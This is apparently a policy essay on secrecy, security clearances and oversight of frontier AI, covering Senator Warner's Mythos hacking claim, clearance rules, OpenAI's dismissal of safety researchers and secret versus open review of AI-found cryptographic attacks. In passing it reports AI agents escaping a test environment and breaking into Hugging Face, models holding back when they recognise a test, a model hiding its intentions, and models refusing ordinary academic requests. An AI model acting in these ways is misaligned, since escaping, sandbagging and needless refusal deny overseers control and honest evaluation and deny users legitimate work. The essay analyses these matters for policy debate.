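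Nobody at the hearing could confirm or correct him. The notice for the Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses, from a trade association and three policy organisations. Three days earlier, Elizabeth Warren had complained in a letter to the chairman that the hearing would have no witnesses from the administration (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

*The Economist* then quoted Warner's remark, and social media users turned it into "NSA confirms a breach". Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, responded that it would be "a mistake to read that literally". He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats.

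Joshi later added an update, which survives in a copy that a user posted on Hacker News. A US official had told him that Warner misunderstood Rudd, who said "hours, not weeks" about a red-team exercise, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find weaknesses.

The official may have been correcting the social media version more than Warner's words, because Warner never said that the break-in was unauthorised, and a red team can really break into a system.

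Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reported a more important difference for the Associated Press on 23 June. An anonymous official, who may or may not have been Joshi's source, said that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run the tests through Project Glasswing, and that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. Finding a vulnerability is considerably easier than exploiting it, and "certain vulnerabilities" is a much smaller claim than "almost all of our classified systems". The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

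An outside expert can confirm what Warner said, because the hearing was webcast. Some kind of test almost certainly took place, since the anonymous accounts agree on that and eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* had already described reports that the NSA was scanning its own systems with Mythos. The general claim that Mythos is good at finding flaws is also easy to believe, because software maintainers have patched flaws it found.

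The expert can't find out the things that would show how alarming the test was:

- how many systems the testers tried, and how many the model got into
- whether it started from outside or already had an account on the network
- how much people and other tools helped it
- whether anyone was defending the systems
- whether the systems were live or copies
- how long a human team would have taken under the same conditions

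On the fifth point, *The NSA Didn’t Say Mythos Hacked America*, a blog post by Virtual Uncle, favors the interpretation that the NSA used replicas but gives no evidence for it.

The last point matters most, because "hours" is remarkable only if people usually need much longer. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that a two-person team, working without a frontier model, had gained initial access to an American weapon system in one hour and full control in a day. It published this without naming the system. The NSA could probably publish a similar paragraph about Mythos, with the number of systems tested and a human comparison, and keep the flaws secret.

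Semafor's *Sen. Warner says job disruptions from AI are a ‘hair on fire’* had already quoted Warner in April as saying that Mythos could "literally break into almost any of our most secure systems". If he had the facts wrong, nobody corrected him in public for about two months. As a member of the Intelligence Committee, he can ask the NSA for the written test results, and the committee's cleared staff can review them. The other members of the Banking Committee had only his statement to rely on when they considered whether to make testing mandatory.

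### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

Congress faced a similar problem with higher stakes in October 2002, when it was deciding whether to authorise war with Iraq. At the request of Democratic senators, the intelligence agencies assessed Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint assessment. They finished the classified text on 1 October, and it ran to more than 90 pages. Three days later they published a much shorter white paper, whose main judgments closely followed the estimate's. The House voted to authorise war on 10 October, and the Senate did so early the next morning.

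The two texts differed most where the agencies had disagreed with each other:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium tubes that Iraq was buying | The Energy Department and the State Department's intelligence office thought they were probably not for enriching uranium | "Some" unnamed specialists thought they were probably for conventional weapons |
| Nuclear programme | The State Department's office saw no compelling case that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive effort to get nuclear weapons | "All intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons" |
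| Small drones | Air Force intelligence thought they were mainly for reconnaissance | No mention of the disagreement |
| Wording of the main judgments | Often began with "we judge" or "we assess" | Often stated the same points as facts |

The white paper acknowledged disagreement about the tubes, but readers couldn't tell that the doubters included the Energy Department. That omission mattered because the department employs the government's centrifuge experts. The doubters were right, and investigators concluded after the invasion that the tubes were for rockets.

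The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public. In Britain that year, Lord Butler's official review similarly criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq for not making the limits of the intelligence clear enough.

Members of Congress could read the full estimate in a secure room, but few did. *The Washington Post* later reported, citing aides who looked after the document, that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read past the five-page summary. Others may have relied on oral briefings. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, knew what the classified text contained and voted against the war. He also pressed the CIA to declassify more. On 7 October, before the vote, its director, George Tenet, released only a few passages, including a judgment that Iraq seemed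 to be avoiding terrorist attacks on the United States for the time being.

The classified estimate's majority view on Iraq's weapons was also badly wrong, and the Senate committee concluded that the underlying intelligence did not support most of the estimate's main judgments. A senator who read every page would have found better reasons for doubt, but acting on them would still have meant siding with a minority of the agencies.

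### Whether briefings inform, bind or mislead

Iraq is good evidence that officials are more candid in secret, because the dissenting agencies put their names to objections that the public never saw. Defenders of classified briefings can also point out that senators have less reason to make speeches without cameras present, and that officials can name a source or describe an unrepaired flaw. Legislators may need those details when the briefing is about a cyber test.

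Officials can still mislead Congress in closed sessions. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee published the summary of its study of CIA interrogation, which found that the agency had repeatedly given the committee inaccurate information. The CIA disputed parts of this. The committee's staff needed several years and more than six million pages of CIA records to reach that finding, so a one-hour briefing for 70 senators would have been unlikely to reveal it.

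A legislator who has been briefed accurately may still be unable to use what she knows. At an open hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified material that this was wrong, but did not say so publicly. The public learned of the programme in June, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of phone records. Like Gravel, Wyden could have disclosed what he knew in the Senate without risking prosecution, but he did not, so the immunity is of limited use even to a determined critic.

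Some members avoid classified briefings because attending can make it harder to speak publicly. A legislator who learns of a flaw from a newspaper can discuss it freely. If she then hears about it in a briefing, she has to remember which details came from which source, and a cautious legislator will stop discussing the subject.

Briefings are probably more candid than public statements, but an oral briefing is a poor basis for a law. A written assessment that records who disagreed is much better, if cleared staff have time to question it. Legislators also need an unclassified version for the public debate, like the answer five senators requested about the rules for releasing models. If the NSA and CAISI disagreed about whether a model had crossed the cyber threshold, that version should report the disagreement and name both agencies, which it could do without describing any attacks.

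## Cleared insiders and uncleared researchers

Members of Congress can see classified information because they hold elected office. Almost everyone else needs a security clearance to see classified findings about AI, and many of the people who know most about frontier models can't get one.

### Who can apply, and how long it takes

Researchers can't apply for a clearance on their own. Under the contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, a company may request clearances only for its own employees and consultants, and only if they need classified information for a classified contract. The company also needs government approval to handle classified information. It may not request extra clearances to build "a cache of cleared employees". It can start the process for a future employee only if that person has accepted a written offer to start work within 45 days of getting the clearance.

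An AI safety nonprofit with no classified contract can't get its staff cleared, however good their work is. A staff member could still get a clearance as a consultant to an agency or a cleared company, but only if someone there wants her advice.

The wait for a clearance is long, though the published figures measure different things. ClearanceJobs provides the newest figures for contractors. The Performance Accountability Council's *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)* covers the whole executive branch, and the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Intelligence Community security clearance process* gives applicants a rough average wait.

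| Applicants | Top Secret | Secret | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors, 2026 | 243 days | 197 days | Average of all cases |
| Executive branch, late 2025 | 205 days | 92 days | Average of the fastest 90 percent |
| Intelligence agencies | 9 to 12 months | Not given separately | Average for the whole process after a conditional job offer |

More than half of contractors' wait for a Top Secret clearance comes after the investigation, while an adjudicator decides. GAO found that 86 percent of the clearance timeliness data it checked for 2024 was inaccurate, and that many of the waiting times reported to Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 were too low.

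A 243-day wait for a clearance is about eight months, longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. A researcher who applies on the day a closed model comes out may get her clearance after anyone can download a comparable model.

Agencies can grant some people temporary access while the investigation continues, normally for up to a year. The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80 percent of people undergoing vetting can start work before a final decision, but only about half of agencies supplied data, and starting work does not necessarily mean having access to classified information. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to over 152,000 in the spring.

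### The citizenship rule

Foreign nationals don't qualify for an American clearance, even if they are permanent residents. The one exception for contractors is a Limited Access Authorization, which the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) describes in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*. It allows access up to the Secret level for one programme or project, and it ends when the work does. The government grants it only if the applicant has rare skills that a specific contract urgently needs, no suitable citizen is readily available, and a senior official approves. The applicant must also go through the type of investigation required for Top Secret, even though the authorization doesn't allow access above Secret.

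The exception does not cover nuclear weapons information or intelligence, so it would do little to help a foreign expert check the Energy Department's nuclear tests of AI models. It would probably not help much with the NSA's hacking tests either.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. The closest recent evidence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), which traced more than 10,000 authors with papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Of these, 34 percent worked in the United States. Thirteen percent of all the authors had taken their first degree there, and 89 percent of that group had stayed, so about two thirds of those working in the United States had taken their first degree abroad.

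An older study, CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, used data from 2022 and a much smaller group of leading researchers. It found that 70 percent of those in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated. (CSET is Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.)

Neither figure measures citizenship. Many of these researchers have become US citizens, while some foreign nationals took their first degree in the United States. If, hypothetically, a third of the foreign-educated authors had become citizens, about 44 percent of the authors working in the United States would still be foreign nationals. The true share could be well above or below that, but few plausible assumptions would make it small.

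Naturalised citizens can apply, but adjudicators weigh close ties to relatives abroad. Having parents in China, for example, may delay an application or lead to its denial. The June directive applied a similar nationality rule to commercial products and made Anthropic withdraw two models. Some of the foreign employees it shut out may have helped build those models.

Britain is less strict about nationality. Vetting there depends mainly on how long an applicant has lived in the country, usually five years for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting, although the intelligence agencies require citizenship.

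### Former officials at AI companies and institutes

AI organisations like to hire people who already have clearances, because they can attend classified meetings straight away and know how agencies work. In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA until that February, to its board and its safety and security committee. In August 2025 Anthropic created a national security advisory council whose members included David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and two former heads of the National Nuclear Security Administration, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby. In Britain, the first advisory board of the taskforce that became UK AISI included both Anne Keast-Butler, who runs the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic pioneer of modern AI.

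Clearances matter for less senior jobs too. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to supply models to the US national laboratories, it said its cleared researchers would advise on safety in nuclear security work. In its job advertisements, UK AISI has typically required basic employment checks and strongly preferred people who could pass a counter-terrorist check, with higher clearances for some posts. The Horizon Fellowship places technology specialists in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks, and generally requires US citizenship for the agency posts.

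Former officials are still bound by their nondisclosure agreements in their new jobs, and many must also submit their writing for prepublication review. A former NSA analyst at a think tank, for example, may have to send her paper on AI hacking to the agency before her editor can publish it.

It is much less clear whether former officials change how their uncleared colleagues behave. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had adopted "information tenting". Staff working on a model code-named Strawberry had to check that a colleague was also in the "tent" before discussing it in shared office space. This closely resembles need to know, and OpenAI had recently recruited Nakasone to its board and strengthened its security team. But the idea that the policy came from the security services is conjecture. OpenAI also feared that foreign competitors would steal its work, and Apple,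 which had no general on its board, kept its phone projects secret from most of its staff for years.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that governments are moving decisions about AI out of ordinary politics by treating AI as an urgent threat. It points to the renaming of the British and American institutes and to outside evaluators working more closely with national security bodies. The argument may be right, but the article names no evaluator that has published less as a result.

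However, people with a security background can write for the public, at least when their organisation expects them to. Jason Matheny ran the US intelligence agencies' research funding body before he founded CSET in 2019, and CSET became known for publishing analysis based on open data. He later moved to RAND, a research organisation that does classified work. In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists 38 ways to steal a frontier model and describes defences against them.

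Hoping for a clearance might also lead researchers to limit their own work. Career advisers sensibly tell people who want government jobs to avoid illegal drugs and keep track of foreign contacts. But a doctoral student who wants a clearance in five years might also turn down a Chinese co-author or delete a paragraph criticising the NSA. This would be hard to detect, because nobody would have classified anything and there would be no record of the missing work. There is no good evidence on how often it happens.

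### Ellsberg's warning to Kissinger

The best-known description of how access to secrets affects a person's judgement comes from Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers. In late 1968 Ellsberg was a RAND analyst who had held several clearances beyond Top Secret. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, was about to become Richard Nixon's national security adviser and receive the same kind of access. In his memoir *Secrets* (2002), Ellsberg recounts telling Kissinger what to expect.

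First, Kissinger would be exhilarated. Then he would feel foolish for having written about these subjects for years without the secret information. Within a few weeks he would start to think everyone who still lacked it was a fool. It would take him two or three years to learn that the secret material was often incomplete or wrong, and by then he would have stopped listening to people without clearances. Whenever one of them spoke, he would wonder what the man would say if he knew what Kissinger knew. Kissinger would become "incapable of learning from most people in the world", including people with far more experience than he had.

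Ellsberg published this more than thirty years after the conversation, when he had long been a critic of government secrecy, so hindsight may have shaped the wording. It is also one man's view of how officials think. Still, he said he had made this mistake himself, and his reasoning is easy to follow. An official who disagrees with an outsider can always suppose that classified information explains the disagreement, and the outsider can't ask him to check.

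Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2014 the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd reported that people rated the same foreign policy information as better when they believed it had been secret. The participants were members of the public, not officials. Experienced analysts may have learned not to overrate secret material, as Ellsberg thought they eventually did, or they may have more pride invested in it.

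The habit of dismissing people who lack clearances would be especially harmful in AI, because so much of the expertise is outside government. Suppose an NSA official has read a classified report in which a model failed most of its hacking tests, and an academic tells him that models sometimes recognise a test and hold back. She hasn't seen the score, but her point is about whether anyone should trust it, so he would be wrong to dismiss her for not having seen it.

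### How far to trust an insider's claim

When Senator Warner repeated what he had heard about Mythos from the head of the NSA, listeners without access had little basis for deciding whether to believe him.

How much an uncleared researcher should trust an official's claim that secret evidence shows a model is dangerous depends on how often officials make such claims when they are false. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a model is dangerous before she hears the claim, and officials make it for 90 percent of dangerous models. If they also make it for 10 percent of safe models, she should raise her estimate to about 79 percent. If they make it for 60 percent of safe models, she should raise it only to about 39 percent. She needs the officials' record of past claims to estimate these rates, and much of that record is classified too.

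People who defend deference to insiders reply that insiders sometimes know the decisive fact, and the history of the US Data Encryption Standard supports them. IBM designed the cipher behind the standard in the 1970s with help from the NSA, and outside cryptographers worried that the agency had planted a weakness in its unexplained tables. Around 1990 two academics, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published a powerful new method of attack, and the tables turned out to resist it unusually well. An IBM designer later confirmed that his team had known about the method in 1974, had strengthened the tables against it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

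The outsiders were right about another complaint, that the cipher's key was too short. In 1998, a civil liberties group built a machine that found a key in under three days. The NSA's secret knowledge settled the question about the tables, but anyone who could estimate the cost of computing could judge whether the key was long enough.

AI questions divide in much the same way. Officials may know that a foreign state has already used a particular model to attack a power grid, and that could rightly outweigh many academic papers on whether such an attack is feasible. But they are unlikely to know more than outside researchers about why models behave as they do. An outsider who hears "if you knew what I know" can reasonably ask what kind of fact the official means, and the official can often answer without revealing the fact itself.

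### Whether familiar threats crowd out others

Classified work covers some risks far better than others. Intelligence agencies have sources on foreign hackers, and the Energy Department has nuclear weapons experts. But most of the evidence on loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against their operators' wishes in ways people can't easily stop, comes from company tests and open research. Officials reading classified reports will therefore see more about hacking and weapons than about loss of control. Critics worry that governments will divide their money and attention the same way.

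American policy fits this pattern fairly well. The 2024 memorandum sent hacking and nuclear risks to classified testing, but it left tests of whether a model could carry out malicious acts autonomously to the civilian AI Safety Institute. Trump's replacement for the memorandum dropped that assignment. Under the June order's hacking threshold, a model that hid its intentions from its developer but was mediocre at hacking wouldn't count as a covered frontier model.

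But the pattern has other explanations. Trump signed the order two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so any government might have addressed hacking first. Counting break-ins is also much easier than measuring whether a model would resist its operators. And politicians who dislike the word "safety" may favour threats that involve a foreign enemy, whether or not they have read a classified report.

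Some evidence points against crowding out. The NSA helped write the October 2026 guidance on what to do when AI agents break their operators' rules, which is a loss-of-control problem. UK AISI kept its research on alignment and control after it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in 2025. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face in July, the incident was both a cyberattack and a loss of control, so even an agency that cared only about cyberattacks would have had to study it.

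The crowding-out argument is a plausible account of how officials divide their attention, but the public evidence doesn't show that clearances caused the emphasis on hacking. Figures on how many cleared staff work on each risk and how those numbers have changed would help test this. Agencies could probably publish rough totals without revealing anything useful to an enemy.

### Academics with clearances

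Governments can also narrow the split by clearing some outsiders. The longest-running American example is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised the government since 1960. Its few dozen members keep their university posts and spend several weeks each summer on questions from government sponsors. Most hold clearances, and a sponsor's request for help also gives them a need to know. An equally qualified professor who simply wanted to check the government's work would lack one.

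JASON has sometimes told officials things they didn't want to hear. In 1995, when some officials and weapons scientists wanted any test ban to permit very small nuclear explosions, a JASON study led by the physicist Sidney Drell concluded that the United States could remain confident in its existing weapons without them. The group released its unclassified conclusions, and that August Bill Clinton backed a complete ban. Academics without clearances could not have made that case nearly as well, because the evidence was in secret test data.

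This is a good reply to Ellsberg, since people who spend most of the year among uncleared colleagues are less likely to forget how to learn from them. But it is a limited check on the government. The sponsor picks the question and can stop paying, as the Pentagon did in 2019 before the National Nuclear Security Administration took over the contract. The members choose their own successors. They are also subject to the citizenship rule, so a panel on frontier models would have to leave out many of the obvious candidates.

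JASON also studied AI, and in an unclassified report in January 2017 it told the Pentagon that there were "no present signs" of a revolution in artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities. It also warned that the neural networks of the day were hard to explain and verify. The warning has held up better than the forecast. Clearances would have done little to improve the forecast, because the most useful information about where AI was heading was in company laboratories, not in government. An AI version of JASON would need the companies' cooperation as well as the government's.

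### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can lose their jobs over company secrets even when no classified information is involved. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently.

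OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The company didn't say what the violations were or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

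The researchers tell it differently. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she told the IT department she no longer needed it. Balesni said he believed the company had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

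In a joint letter of 8 October, they denied leaking the concerns that *The Information* had reported in September about whether OpenAI could still monitor its Astra model. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also said the abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak up, and that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors less access.

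Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. The reasons Korbak and Wang report also concern quite different conduct, so it is harder to believe either that METR explains everything or that the timing was pure coincidence. OpenAI has the investigation's findings and may have privacy reasons for not publishing them. Until someone independent reads them and checks how the company treated similar breaches by other staff, outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth.

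The effect on colleagues may resemble that of a security investigation, but company confidentiality rests mainly on contracts and trade secret law, so an employee who talks too freely usually risks her job and a lawsuit rather than ten years in prison. Foreign nationals can be given access to confidential company information. A company can also waive confidentiality whenever it likes, while no agency head could release former officials from their secrecy agreements as easily. Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. After a public outcry, it told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

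On the other hand, company secrets have no default expiry date and are mostly beyond the reach of FOIA. Cleared officials can take a complaint to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, while staff at AI companies have patchier protections. A California law in force since January 2026 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to the right people inside the company, but it doesn't obviously cover what an employee tells an outside evaluator.

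METR's researchers could investigate the Hugging Face incident without clearances because OpenAI agreed to give them access. They published a detailed report in late August, sooner than most of them could have gotten a Secret clearance. But OpenAI can refuse access next time.

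## Whether secret review catches errors

Critics of classified testing often argue that work only cleared people can read contains more undetected mistakes than work open to everyone. Fewer people read it, they tend to have similar training, and the agency that produced it usually picks them. Defenders can reply that five specialists with full access and months to review the work will find more mistakes than thousands of people who could read it but never do.

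### Why secrecy hides most of the evidence

The cleanest test is to plant errors in a document and count how many the reviewers find. In 2008, Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each paper they gave to medical journal reviewers, and the average reviewer found fewer than three. If each reviewer independently had a 29 percent chance of catching any given error, two reviewers would catch about half the errors, five would catch about 82 percent, and twenty would catch nearly all.

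A panel of five reviewers can do fairly well if its members have different blind spots. But if all five have the same training, they may all miss the same error, and adding a sixth with that training won't help much.

An agency could run this experiment on its own classified reports and publish only the detection rates, but none seems to have done so. The remaining evidence comes from secrets that later became public. These are a skewed sample, because governments choose most of what they declassify and are reluctant to reveal their mistakes. Counts of known errors are also skewed, because everyone can see the mistakes found in public papers, while those in secret papers may never be counted. Open work can therefore look worse simply because people check it.

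Cryptography provides the best evidence on whether secret review catches errors, because several of its secrets came out and academics were working on the same problems independently. Even that evidence is thin. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

### The Data Encryption Standard

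The Data Encryption Standard is a fairly good case for secret review. The government published IBM's cipher in 1975 and adopted it in 1977. Its designers had secretly guarded against an attack that academics didn't publish until 1990.

Thomas Johnson wrote in an internal NSA history, since declassified, that the agency had helped to strengthen the cipher's tables but had also tried to get IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 64-bit key would have taken 256 times as long to find by trial as a 56-bit one. In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two academic critics of the cipher, estimated that a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in about a day. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found one in a public demonstration.

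The short key was a weakness, but it was a deliberate trade-off rather than an undetected mistake, since the NSA had wanted an even shorter one. Secrecy hid that trade-off from the people it would affect.

The closest thing to an error that secret review missed came to light in 1993, when Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published another method of attack. The tables resist it much less well than they could have, which suggests that neither IBM nor the NSA had prepared for it. The attack needs about nine trillion blocks of known text, so it was never much of a practical threat, and open researchers had also taken 18 years to find it.

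### The secret discovery of public-key cryptography

In older forms of encryption, both sides need the same secret key, so they have to find a safe way to share it first. Public-key cryptography removes that problem. Anyone can lock a message with a key that the recipient has published, but only the recipient can unlock it.

In 1970, James Ellis of Britain's GCHQ worked out that public-key cryptography was possible. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a related one in 1974. Diffie and Hellman published the idea in 1976, and a team at MIT followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method and is still widely used. GCHQ disclosed its work only in December 1997, 24 years after Cocks's discovery and a few weeks after Ellis died.

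GCHQ's mathematicians were right, and about four years ahead, which counts against the idea that secret work is generally worse. But they had trouble knowing they were right. Williamson held back an improved version of his method for about two years because he had come to doubt the whole theory and couldn't prove it was secure.

People came to trust RSA, which nobody has proved secure, because many mathematicians tried to break it and failed. A small secret group can't produce that kind of evidence on its own.

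### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the police, with legal authorisation, decrypt them using stored keys. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. To reassure the public, the government let five outside experts examine it. They reported in July that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack through a shortcut. They had only a few weeks and relied partly on the NSA's account of its own tests.

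Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system around the Skipjack cipher. The safeguard meant to guarantee police access was so weak that a user could bypass it and keep the encryption. The flaw became public in June 1994, about ten months after the panel's report. Blaze had never seen the cipher itself and worked by studying how a prototype device supplied by the NSA behaved.

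The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998, nearly five years after the panel reported. Academics soon found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published a practical break of the full cipher. The panel was therefore right about Skipjack, though narrowly. The mistake was in a part of the system that the panel had left for a later report.

These cases probably make secret work look better than it usually is, because the NSA and GCHQ employ some of the best cryptographers in the world. Other secret ciphers have done much worse. In 2023 the Dutch firm Midnight Blue reported on TETRA, a radio standard from the 1990s that police and emergency services use in many countries. One of its secret ciphers reduced an 80-bit key to an effective 32 bits, which an ordinary computer can search quickly. The designers probably did this on purpose, to satisfy export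 rules. But many buyers relied on the cipher for more than two decades without knowing about the weakness.

### Anthropic's lattice papers

Two disclosures in late 2026 allow a more direct comparison, because AI models made both sets of discoveries and only one set is public.

On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. An internal version of its model Claude found the results. In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reported for the security news site The Record that three of the papers support the security of lattice systems and the fourth describes a new quantum attack.

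Anthropic shared the results on 16 November with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). CIRG has 21 named members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. At least five work outside the United States. A panel that required American security clearances would have excluded most foreign nationals, because clearances are usually limited to US citizens.

The group published its assessment on the same day as the papers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack's running time grows roughly as

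*n*^(poly(*k*) · log *n*)

where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some polynomial in *k*. For a fixed *k*, this grows much more slowly than researchers had expected as *n* increases, which is why the result matters in theory. But the two standards at issue, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, keep *n* at 256 and become more secure by increasing *k*. Even against their smallest versions, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is hopeless. The group expected others to improve the attack soon and left open whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards.

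How easily outsiders can check a result like this depends on its form. In July, Matthew Green, who later joined the review group, wrote about earlier AI-found attacks in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Green 2026). He explained that a complete break is easy to verify, because the discoverer can send over the code and anyone can watch it recover keys. Nobody can run an attack that takes more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, so readers need a proof to check it.

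Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean confirms that the proofs establish the formal statements, but someone still has to check that those statements match the claims in the papers. Martin reported that, by Anthropic's account, only AI models had done so by 1 December. Because the files are public, any mathematician who knows Lean can repeat that comparison.

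Anthropic's openness also had limits. Rumours spread in the two weeks between the private briefing and publication, including false claims on social media that someone had broken RSA. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found no public evidence of a practical break. Publication ended that argument within a day or so, because anyone could read the papers and see that they were about something else.

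### The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

Two days after the lattice papers came out, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the new standards. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography already in use. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI confirming that each company had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, did not affect the new standards, and were unrelated to the lattice papers.

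They named no algorithm, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. There is an obvious case for withholding a working attack on encryption that millions of systems can't quickly replace. But it left the public with very little to check:

| What an outsider might ask | Lattice papers | Withheld weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithms? | Certain lattice problems related to ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Some cryptography in current use |
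| How does the attack work? | Published in full | Withheld |
| Is the mathematics right? | Anyone can run the Lean proofs | Officials say the discovery is valid |
| What would an attack cost? | Far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations | No figure; "no immediate threat" |
| Who has checked it? | A panel with named members, and now anyone who wants to | Government agencies and unnamed experts |

The official confirmations are decent evidence that the weaknesses are real. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told reporters that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". But *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. The British confirmation is a second opinion only if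 British mathematicians checked the attack themselves rather than accepting the NSA's assessment, and outsiders don't know which they did. The companies' separate discoveries would also support each other if both had found the same weakness, but it is unclear from their statement whether they did.

Both companies have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is more persuasive than their statements, because the replacement is expensive and they would be unlikely to do it for a result they doubted. But it doesn't show which systems are in most danger.

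*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects some outsiders' guesses about what the problem was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, concluded from the NSA's wording that it was probably a conventional attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common alternative to RSA. He thought RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, had heard from a source he trusted that one particular curve was broken, according to Soghoian, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than most people do.

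Secrecy does the least damage when the advice would be sensible without the secret finding. Organisations need the new standards to protect against future quantum computers, so moving to them is a good idea even if the finding is overstated. But a hospital that can't replace its systems for two years has to decide what to use in the meantime, and Valsorda and Prince would advise it differently. Soghoian also worries that frightened organisations will rush the change and take down important systems.

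The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", which is the most awkward fact in these cases for supporters of openness. Academics were free to study the affected mathematics but apparently missed the problem until AI models found it. If the NSA already knew, secret reviewers had caught an error that open review had missed, and had kept it to themselves, much as they did with the attack on IBM's cipher. Only people with access to classified information can say whether that happened.

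Outside reviewers may also find the next result much harder to check if they can't use the AI models that helped produce it. CIRG used AI models to refine the lattice attack and estimate the computing resources it would need. Anthropic and OpenAI are now strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and Grubbs (2026) writes in *Un cri de cœur chiffré* that models have begun to refuse his colleagues' ordinary academic requests.

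### When a small cleared panel is enough

A small panel of people with security clearances can replace open review when the question is narrow and the panel's members can settle it themselves. For example, a few good mathematicians could probably determine in days whether a particular attack on encryption works, especially if it runs on an ordinary computer. There is therefore little reason to doubt the agencies when they say the December weaknesses are valid.

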